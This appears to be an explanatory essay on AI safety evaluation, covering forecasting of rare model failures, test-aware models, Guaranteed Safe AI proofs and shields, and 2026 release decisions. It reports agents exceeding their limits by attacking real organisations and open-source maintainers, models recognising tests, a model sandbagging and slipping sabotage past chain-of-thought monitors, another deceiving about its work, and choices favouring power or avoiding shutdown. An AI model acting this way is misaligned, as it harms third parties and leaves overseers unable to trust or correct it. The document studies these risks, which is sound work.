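Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied commercial models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of these researchers were at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their method uses the variation in a model's answers to the same request. A test that records one answer per request shows only whether the model failed that time. The *elicitation probability* of a request is the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. This can be one in a million for one request and one in a hundred for another, even if the model refused both in the test.

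Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. For large n,

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−b),

where C and b are constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. They estimate these from the ten highest values in the test and use the formula to predict what will happen with many more requests. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, such values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

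In an invented example, a tester tries 1,000 requests. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. A tenfold increase in requests therefore divides the size of the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that every further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again.

| One request in | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-6 | Measured |
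| 1,000 | 10^-4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^-2.67, or about 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^-1.78, or about 0.017 | Forecast |

The model would almost certainly have refused every request in the test. But among 100,000 requests, the tester should expect at least one that would succeed about once in every 60 attempts.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They calculated the probability that the Claude models would give one specific harmful answer to each request, which takes much less computation than collecting many answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest such probability in a simulated deployment of 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were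 within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the settings, the average error was larger, about 1.7 orders of magnitude or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates give a developer false confidence, and the new method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

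The method also worked reasonably well for behaviour that no user had asked for. Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power or keep it from being shut down. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers note that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

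They also ran a smaller test using real answers instead of calculated probabilities, and correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts are useful as warnings because if one shows that a failure is likely at the scale of a planned release, the developer can fix it before users encounter it. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence because it depends on only ten measurements and on the assumption that the pattern continues. Nobody has tested that assumption at the scale of a large service, because the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. The method also provides no confidence level, although Jones and colleagues suggest adding a measure of uncertainty.

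### Users who search for failures

All these estimates concern a stated distribution of inputs, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when it changes. A simple bound covers modest changes. If no input becomes more than K times as common as before, then

new failure probability ≤ K × old failure probability.

If the old probability was one in a billion and K is 1,000, the new one is at most one in a million.

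This bound gives no protection against someone who is trying to make the model fail, because once they find a request that works, they can send it every time. If that request was one in a trillion of the original inputs, it is now all of theirs, so K is a trillion and the bound is above 1. In an extreme case, a model might fail only if a request contains a secret phrase. Its failure rate over ordinary requests could be too low to measure, and an estimate of that rate could be exactly right, but anyone who knew the phrase could make the model fail every time.

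Safety against deliberate misuse depends on how hard failures are to find rather than how common they are. A model with many weaknesses that are hard to find could be safer than one with a single well-known weakness. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported an automated technique that gets around even the best defences and works for many different requests.

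Developers can search for failures themselves without assuming a distribution. Jones and colleagues note that the results can mislead, because a search may find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them, or miss common ones because the developers looked in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing doesn't support any estimate of the probability of failure unless the testers can say how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

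### Models that recognise a test

Ladkin and Littlewood's example of software with a hidden maintenance mode shows how a program can pass every test and still fail in use. That program met the dangerous input by accident, but a language model might behave differently during a test because it detects signs of one. If it misbehaves only when it detects no such signs, and every test contains them, the failure rate in testing will be zero however many tests the developer runs, and no finite K will relate that rate to the rate in use.

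Wu and Hilton suggest that low probability estimation could help here. The tester would define a distribution broad enough that any input the model might meet in use has some chance of appearing, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action across that distribution. The tester would not have to produce the inputs that trigger such an action, so the model would have no test to recognise.

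This would require extremely small estimates. If one input in a million from the broad distribution resembles real use, a failure rate of one in a million in real use could contribute as little as 10^-12 to the total. The tester would have to show that the total is no higher than that. A catastrophe would also have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not cause one by accident on the many strange inputs in the rest of the distribution. No current method comes close to doing this for a large model.

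There is now evidence for this concern. OpenAI has replaced GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in September 2026, with a successor described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the new model is less safe than its predecessor, despite similar scores on safety tests. That may be right, but recognising a test could bias the scores in either direction. The model might behave better than usual in order to pass, or it might take more risks because it concludes that nothing it does is real.

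### A measured rate of 29.2%

AISI faced this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. The test followed an incident in July 2026, when AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks on which AI agents practise cyberattacks. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that in 10 of those runs, an agent went outside its task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Most of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in versions not sold to the public.

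Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues then built a safe version of this situation in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). A language model wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent is working on a difficult cybersecurity exercise, its earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Another model simulated the internet, so the agent could harm no one. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted how often the agent attacked open-source software outside the exercise. Astra carried such an attack through to its last stage in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios.

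This is a real measurement, and a worrying one. It would be a mistake, however, to conclude that Astra does this in 29.2% of its work. The instructions for writing the scenarios included guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour. The researchers had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block it. To get a rate for deployment, one would have to add up, over every type of task,

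share of all tasks × rate of attempts × chance that the safeguards fail.

The test measured only the middle factor, for one unusual type of task. Using two invented figures, if one task in 10,000 were of this type and the safeguards stopped nine attempts in ten, these tasks would contribute about three attacks per million tasks. If one task in 100 were of this type, the contribution would be a hundred times as high, and other types of task could add more. The safeguards may also fail more often against a model that is good at getting past them. AISI warned that monitoring and isolation could become less reliable as models improve at escaping and become harder to oversee.

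The result also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After the researchers added one sentence, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49 (8%). That is still a high rate for an action that the instructions plainly forbid, and with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

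The simulation is another source of doubt. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. Souly and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their test and think it may have caused some of the attacks, but they still find the behaviour concerning. The July incident supports their concern, since other models took similar actions on the real internet.

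Some features of the test make 29.2% an underestimate of what Astra would attempt. Many runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a false identity, so longer runs might have produced more completed attacks. Five runs per scenario are also too few to detect small probabilities. An agent with a 5% chance of attacking in a given scenario has a 77% chance of not attacking in any of the five runs. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues needs these small probabilities, but calculating them requires more computation for an agent that may take 200 turns than for a single sentence.

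OpenAI's own tests gave much lower rates for the same model.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated exercises: completed an attack outside the task | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks: more serious warnings | 34 (0.06%) | 73 (0.13%) |
| OpenAI's test of staying within the authorised target: went beyond it | 0% | 48% |

The OpenAI figures come from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI saw Astra complete attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both can be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary coding work and worse after failing at a hard task several times. The coding tasks are probably closer to how most people use the model, but AISI's scenarios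 resemble the conditions in which agents have already caused harm. A customer who knows only one of these rates could draw the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. For example, if the 0% in the table came from 100 independent runs, it would support only a 3% upper bound on the failure rate, and only for situations like those in the test.

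AISI later tried the same kind of test on more models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of them sometimes carried out such attacks, and Mythos 5 did so most often. When a model held back, its recorded reasoning sometimes described the attack as harmful or out of scope, and sometimes described practical obstacles. The researchers call these results indicative, because the reasons were often mixed or hard to interpret. The reasons still matter for prediction, because if a model refrains only when an attack is too difficult, a more capable successor may carry it out. A low rate today would then be poor evidence about the next version.

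AISI could design these scenarios because the July incident had shown it what to look for. It regards past incidents as a valuable guide for testing, but says that a full assessment also requires finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent and open technical question. The methods for estimating a failure's probability all need a check that counts it, and testers can't write that check until someone has thought of the failure.

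## Guaranteed Safe AI: safety proved relative to a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers state mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, then prove that an AI system causes no others, or causes them with at most a stated probability. This would replace testing for known failures. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. Their proofs would be about a model of the world, so the guarantees would hold only if that model is accurate enough.

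### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The *world model* predicts what will happen if the AI system produces a given output. For the ACAS Xu networks, a model of how aircraft move lets engineers make claims about collisions, not only about the advice the networks give. The *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, or how often an unacceptable one may occur. The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a proof or a bound that others can check.

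Dalrymple and colleagues add two demanding conditions. The specification should state the level of risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model must include every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, if feasible, overstate the danger where it is uncertain.

The AI system can remain a black box. Suppose an AI proposes a plan for running a power grid, together with a proof that the plan is safe. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, even if the proof was very hard to find.

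The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| | Weakest levels | Middle levels | Strongest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that scientists have made; 3: such models, fully audited by experts | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
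| Specification (0 to 7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with some learned concepts; 5: parts written by AI and audited by people | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything that people might want |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 0: none; 1 to 5: tests, from improvised ones to automated attacks that use the system's internal states | 6 and 7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: searches with known coverage after a limited time; 9: a valid bound on failure; 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

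Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Engineers can mix levels within a system, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and its users more loosely.

### Why the proposal does not rely on testing

Tests find real faults, but a system can pass them and still be unsafe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can also miss a saboteur's hidden trigger, or fail to notice that a system behaves well only during tests. Powerful AI is likely to create new situations as people use it, so Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers should assume distribution shift will occur.

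Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but it doesn't show that safety requires proof, because engineers calculate the loads on a bridge and add a margin without proving that the bridge will stand.

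The paper gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without help from its test driver, and suggests that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the testing rule, the record supports that claim with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is three failures per million miles.

### A shield for a delivery robot

A *shield* is a program that checks each action an AI agent selects and replaces any that are too dangerous. Its world model is usually a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. The specification limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

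Suppose a robot delivers a parcel by driving along two corridors and through a doorway. The unsafe state is a collision, and the specification allows collisions in at most 2% of deliveries.

| State | Action | Probability of collision | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corridor | Drive slowly | 0 | Second corridor |
| First corridor | Drive fast | 0.01 | Second corridor |
| Second corridor | Drive slowly | 0 | Doorway |
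| Second corridor | Drive fast | 0.01 | Doorway |
| Doorway | Cross | 0.01 | Parcel delivered |

For each action, the shield calculates the probability of a collision if the robot takes that action now and the safest ones afterwards. It blocks the action if the result exceeds 0.02. A robot that drives fast in the first corridor and slowly in the second still has to cross the doorway, so its risk is

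0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

This is just within the limit, and the shield allows it. When the robot reaches the second corridor, the calculation for driving fast there again gives 0.0199, and the shield allows that too. But a robot that drives fast in both corridors has a collision probability of

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297.

Every action passes the check, but the total risk exceeds the limit because the check ignores the risk the robot has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with the same structure to show that shields which judge each action separately give no overall guarantee.

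A shield with memory solves this problem. If the robot has driven fast in the first corridor, the shield makes it drive slowly in the second. The probability of a collision is then at most 0.0199, whatever the agent tries to do.

This bound depends on the probabilities in the table. Suppose the true risk at the doorway is 0.05 because staff often leave a trolley behind the door. A robot that drives fast once then has a collision probability of

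0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595,

which is three times the limit. Even a robot that drives slowly all the way has a risk of 0.05. The shield's calculation still gives 0.0199, and the proof contains no mistake.

Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. Suppose they have shown that the doorway risk is at most 0.015. By the 3/p rule, about 200 crossings without a collision would support that bound at 95% confidence. With 0.015 in the table, driving fast even once would give a total risk of about 0.025, so the shield makes the robot drive slowly throughout. The limit then holds for any true doorway risk up to 0.015, but deliveries take longer.

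### What a shield can and cannot promise

If the specification allows no risk, a shield can guarantee safety without interfering with any agent that is already safe. Heck and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general when the specification allows some risk.

In the proof, an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room, it can take a harmless action or one that certainly leads to disaster, and the overall probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. An agent that would take the disastrous action in only one of the rooms meets this limit, but one that would take it in both does not. When an agent in the left room tries to take the disastrous action, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the right room, so it must either block some agents that meet the limit or allow some that break it.

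Like IDx-DR's average sensitivity, the limit does not protect in every case. An agent can comply with it and still be certain to meet disaster in the left room.

Heck and colleagues developed shields that at first allow only the safest actions. After each run, the shield permits a riskier action if even the worst agent it would then allow keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set limit. They tested this on a simulated drone delivery with a limit of 20%. Without a shield, one agent reached an unsafe state with probability 24%. A shield that ruled out all avoidable risk allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. Another, which judged each action separately, allowed them all and left the risk at 24%. The new shield allowed 54% of the actions and kept the risk to about 16%.

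These guarantees assume that the engineers know the whole decision process. The largest model in the experiments had about 87,000 states. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) also uses shields to prevent collisions in driving simulators, which are more realistic but still built by programmers.

### Perception contracts

The delivery robot's shield also needs the robot's current state as input. A car has to infer its state from camera images, and nobody can formally define the correct interpretation of every image. A *perception contract* avoids the need for such a definition by stating how large the vision system's errors may be. Engineers then prove that the controller is safe as long as the errors stay within that range.

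Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and can stop within 10 metres. A neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle ten times a second, and the controller brakes at the first estimate of 13 metres or less. Let E be the largest amount by which the network overestimates the distance. The estimate before the car brakes was above 13 metres, so the true distance at that moment was more than 13 − E. The car then travelled one more metre, so it begins to brake at a distance of more than

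13 − E − 1 = 12 − E metres.

The car stops in time if 12 − E is at least 10. The contract is therefore that the network never overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres.

The proof doesn't involve pixels, so the network can be any size. Testers still have to use the 3/p rule to bound how often the network breaks the contract. If the brakes work as modeled, the probability of a collision is no higher than that bound.

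The contract also helps engineers decide what to do when the network is less accurate, as it may be in fog. At 5 metres per second, the car needs only 2.5 metres to stop, and the same controller can tolerate an overestimate of 10 metres. The operator could let the car drive at half speed in fog if tests in fog support the looser contract.

### Contracts for language-model agents

A perception contract is one kind of *assume-guarantee contract*, which guarantees a component's result as long as a stated assumption holds. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of such contracts for agents that use a language model to plan and act. Each layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption.

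In one example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit residents in Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring them water if they need it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

- Before the robot observes its surroundings, the *user layer* checks the plan against the request, the rules and the caregiver's authority. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- The *operational layer* checks that the surroundings match the conditions for which engineers certified the robot. It cancels the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
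- The *functional layer* monitors the robot's movements and stops it if a resident steps into its path.

The paper argues convincingly that a filter on the language model's text cannot replace all three checks, because each check needs information that becomes available only at that stage. Its stronger claim, that three layers are the minimum, is hard to refute because the paper treats any simpler working design as implicitly having three layers.

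The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. Suppose they hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995. However the failures depend on each other,

P(safe) ≥ 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.995 − 2 = 0.965.

Unlike a reactor's two shutdown channels, the layers are not backups for each other, so their failure probabilities add up.

If engineers also know how often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have succeeded, they can calculate the exact probability:

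P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational | user) × P(functional | user and operational).

Another formula in the paper, intended to tighten the first bound, is wrong. It adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. If three layers each fail in 10% of runs, and always in the same runs, the formula gives a 100% probability of safety, but the true figure is 90%. The error matters because layers that share a language model may all fail at once, as Bensalem and colleagues warn.

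Engineers also lack reliable values to put into these formulas. The steps of an agent's run depend on each other, so standard statistical bounds do not apply to them directly. Testers could instead treat each whole run on an independently chosen task as one sample, but they would need many more runs, and would have to collect new ones whenever the developer changed the model. Bensalem and colleagues regard the formulas as a target for certification and do not claim that anyone can yet use them to issue certificates.

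They prefer yes-or-no certification where it is achievable, but call it "ill-defined" for a language-model agent as a whole, because the model can produce different plans from the same instruction and the agent works with noisy sensors in uncertain surroundings.

Randomness makes many yes-or-no claims false, but it doesn't make them meaningless, so "ill-defined" seems too strong. The claim that a robot never exceeds one metre per second is clear even if the robot's plans are random, and a reliable speed limiter can make it true for every plan. The claim that an agent always understands a caregiver's request is harder to define and would almost certainly be false.

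### What a proof leaves out

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause the Perseverance Mars lander's software to fail. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

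Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties, and they suggest extending proofs down to the chips and sensors.

The gap is much wider when safety depends on human bodies, minds or societies. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating it in a complete human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need data about the body's initial state. Google scientists have mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the biological knowledge needed for such proofs to a thousand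 years of progress.

Some harms are also hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's answer spreads misinformation depends on who repeats it and where, and a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Developers can specify something easier to measure instead, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system that plans well may satisfy the substitute and still cause the harm, so a specification that works for a weak system may fail for a stronger one.

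Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has theoretical limits as well as practical ones, partly because even simplified forms of semantic self-verification, in which a system checks the meaning of its own output, are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone does not make verification impractical. Verifying a neural network is also NP-complete, yet verifiers now handle the ACAS Xu networks quickly.

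Effects that the model leaves out are harder to deal with. Suppose the delivery robot sometimes parks in front of a fire exit. The table has no state for a blocked exit, so the robot could block one on every delivery without breaking the specification. Engineers cannot solve this by adding a margin to the probabilities, because the table has no probability for that event.

### Replies to the objections

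Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world. A world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over an informal argument. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the probability that it is false limits how strong the overall guarantee can be.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's own model might exist only in its weights, where nobody can audit it. They doubt that anyone can create a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable.

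"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests modelling people by listing their possible behaviours without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour on the list. This could work for a pedestrian, whose speed is limited, but it is much less useful for someone who reads a chatbot's answer and could do almost anything with it.

A guarantee can also take doubts about the model into account. Suppose a plan of n steps is safe in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

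(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong. If such signs appear, a trustworthy backup system should take over and bring the AI system to a safe state.

Bengio's version of the approach uses many theories of the world instead of one, and gives each a probability based on the data. He and his colleagues propose judging an action by the most alarming theory that remains plausible, because an average over the theories could hide a serious danger that only one unlikely theory predicts.

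Suppose one of the theories is true and had probability q before any data arrived. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its probability will never fall below δ × q as data arrive. As long as it doesn't, a system that considers every theory at or above that level will include the true one, so the highest probability of harm under any of those theories is an upper bound on the real probability.

Suppose three theories started with equal probabilities of 1/3, and the AI proposes an action.

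| Theory | Probability after the data | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average probability of harm is about 0.8%. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the cut-off is 0.05/3, or 1.7%. This excludes theory C and gives a bound of 2%. At 99% confidence the cut-off falls to 0.33%, so theory C is included and the bound rises to 50%. A cautious system would block the action until it had more evidence against theory C.

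The bound holds only if one of the theories is true, so it does not cover effects that all of them leave out. The probabilities are also hard to calculate, so Bengio proposes training neural networks to approximate them. Errors in the approximation could make the bound wrong.

A more practical reply is to prove narrower claims. A comment published with Dickson's essay calls the virus example a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also suggest computers that provably block logins without the correct credentials and AI chips that work only in a permitted area. Specifications for such devices can be short, and their world models can leave out most of the world.

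However, the comment is only partly right, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also describes an AI biologist that would verify that the risk of harmful uses of a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal.

In the online discussion of Dickson's essay, a collaborator of Max Tegmark's replied that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Another participant supported designing software this way but found the proposals "wildly unrealistic". Both positions are reasonable, since good design can make a program easier to verify but not the behavior of the people it affects.

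### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with a £59 million programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple led the programme at first. It is developing a platform where people can write world models and specifications and check proofs. It also set out to develop the machine learning that the method needs. ARIA planned to give a single team £18 million for the second phase of that work, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

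In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection process for that team. ARIA (2025) said it would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because it now expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon. It expanded its work on the platform instead.

Dalrymple no longer leads the programme. *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, names Ammann as director. Like Dalrymple, she was one of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal. ARIA is now moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is giving eight projects £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. According to ARIA, the projects' aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android phones and other devices. ARIA also accepts new proposals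 and reviews them quarterly, but expects to fund only a few.

The new focus avoids the most serious objections, because engineers can specify what a program should do far more precisely than they can specify what is good for society. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

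## Deploying highly capable AI with some risk remaining

Nobody has proved a general-purpose language model safe, so a company that releases one accepts whatever risk remains after its tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both decided to accept such risk in September 2026. They described it in words and test scores, not as a probability of catastrophe.

### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-6 Astra

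OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, announced that Astra was the company's first model at this level. In one test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

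OpenAI nevertheless believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our Preparedness Framework." The 2025 edition of the framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework did not specify how unlikely such harm must be, so the claim means only that Astra met a standard OpenAI wrote and applied itself.

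The published figures describe parts of the system. In tests with requests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten such requests and the results were independent, the chance of getting past the model at least once would be

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

Filters outside the model and closer monitoring of risky accounts should stop some of these attempts, but we cannot work out how many from the refusal rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. At that rate, about two in every 1,000 attacks like those in the test would succeed.

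Developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over this text than its predecessor, Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past them. OpenAI points out that the testers had asked for this behaviour and that Astra breaks fewer safety rules overall. But OpenAI relies on monitoring as a second layer of defence in case the model's training fails, and this layer is weaker for Astra than it was for Sol.

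The company's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Outside the company, AISI tested Astra before release and measured the attacks described earlier. OpenAI also submitted Astra to the US government for review, but the standards for these reviews are confidential and neither side has to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

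### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining to the Wall Street Journal why the company pulled it. Jain said the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

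The decision shows that OpenAI's process can stop a release. It shows less about how much risk OpenAI accepts, because OpenAI explained the decision by comparing the model with its predecessor. If a company required only that each model be no worse than the last, it could keep releasing dangerous models after releasing one. A fixed limit would prevent this, as it does for medical devices that change after approval.

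Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, as "low". This is the risk that a model causes harm by acting against its developers' intentions. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had called the risk of sabotage "very low" but not completely negligible. METR, which tests how well AI models act on their own, reviewed that report and broadly agreed with its conclusion, but not with all of its reasoning.

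It may be more honest to give a verbal rating, such as "low", than a number nobody can support, but readers cannot add up verbal ratings. Ten releases rated "low" have a combined risk of about one in 100,000 if "low" means one in a million for each release, and almost one in ten if it means one in a hundred.

### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) considers how developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models, could use safety cases, as nuclear operators do. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that its system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes this to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

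At the end of September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat for rewards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

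卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, explains the procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent with a separate assessment of the risk, to which the team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can then each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

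The dissent is a sensible precaution because, as Ord and colleagues pointed out, the argument behind a risk estimate may be wrong. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model, and the procedure sets no limit on risk. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also do not apply to deployment. Mowshowitz would also count an attempt at serious misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because an attempt shows that one layer of protection has failed.

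On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

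Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned only from talking to employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

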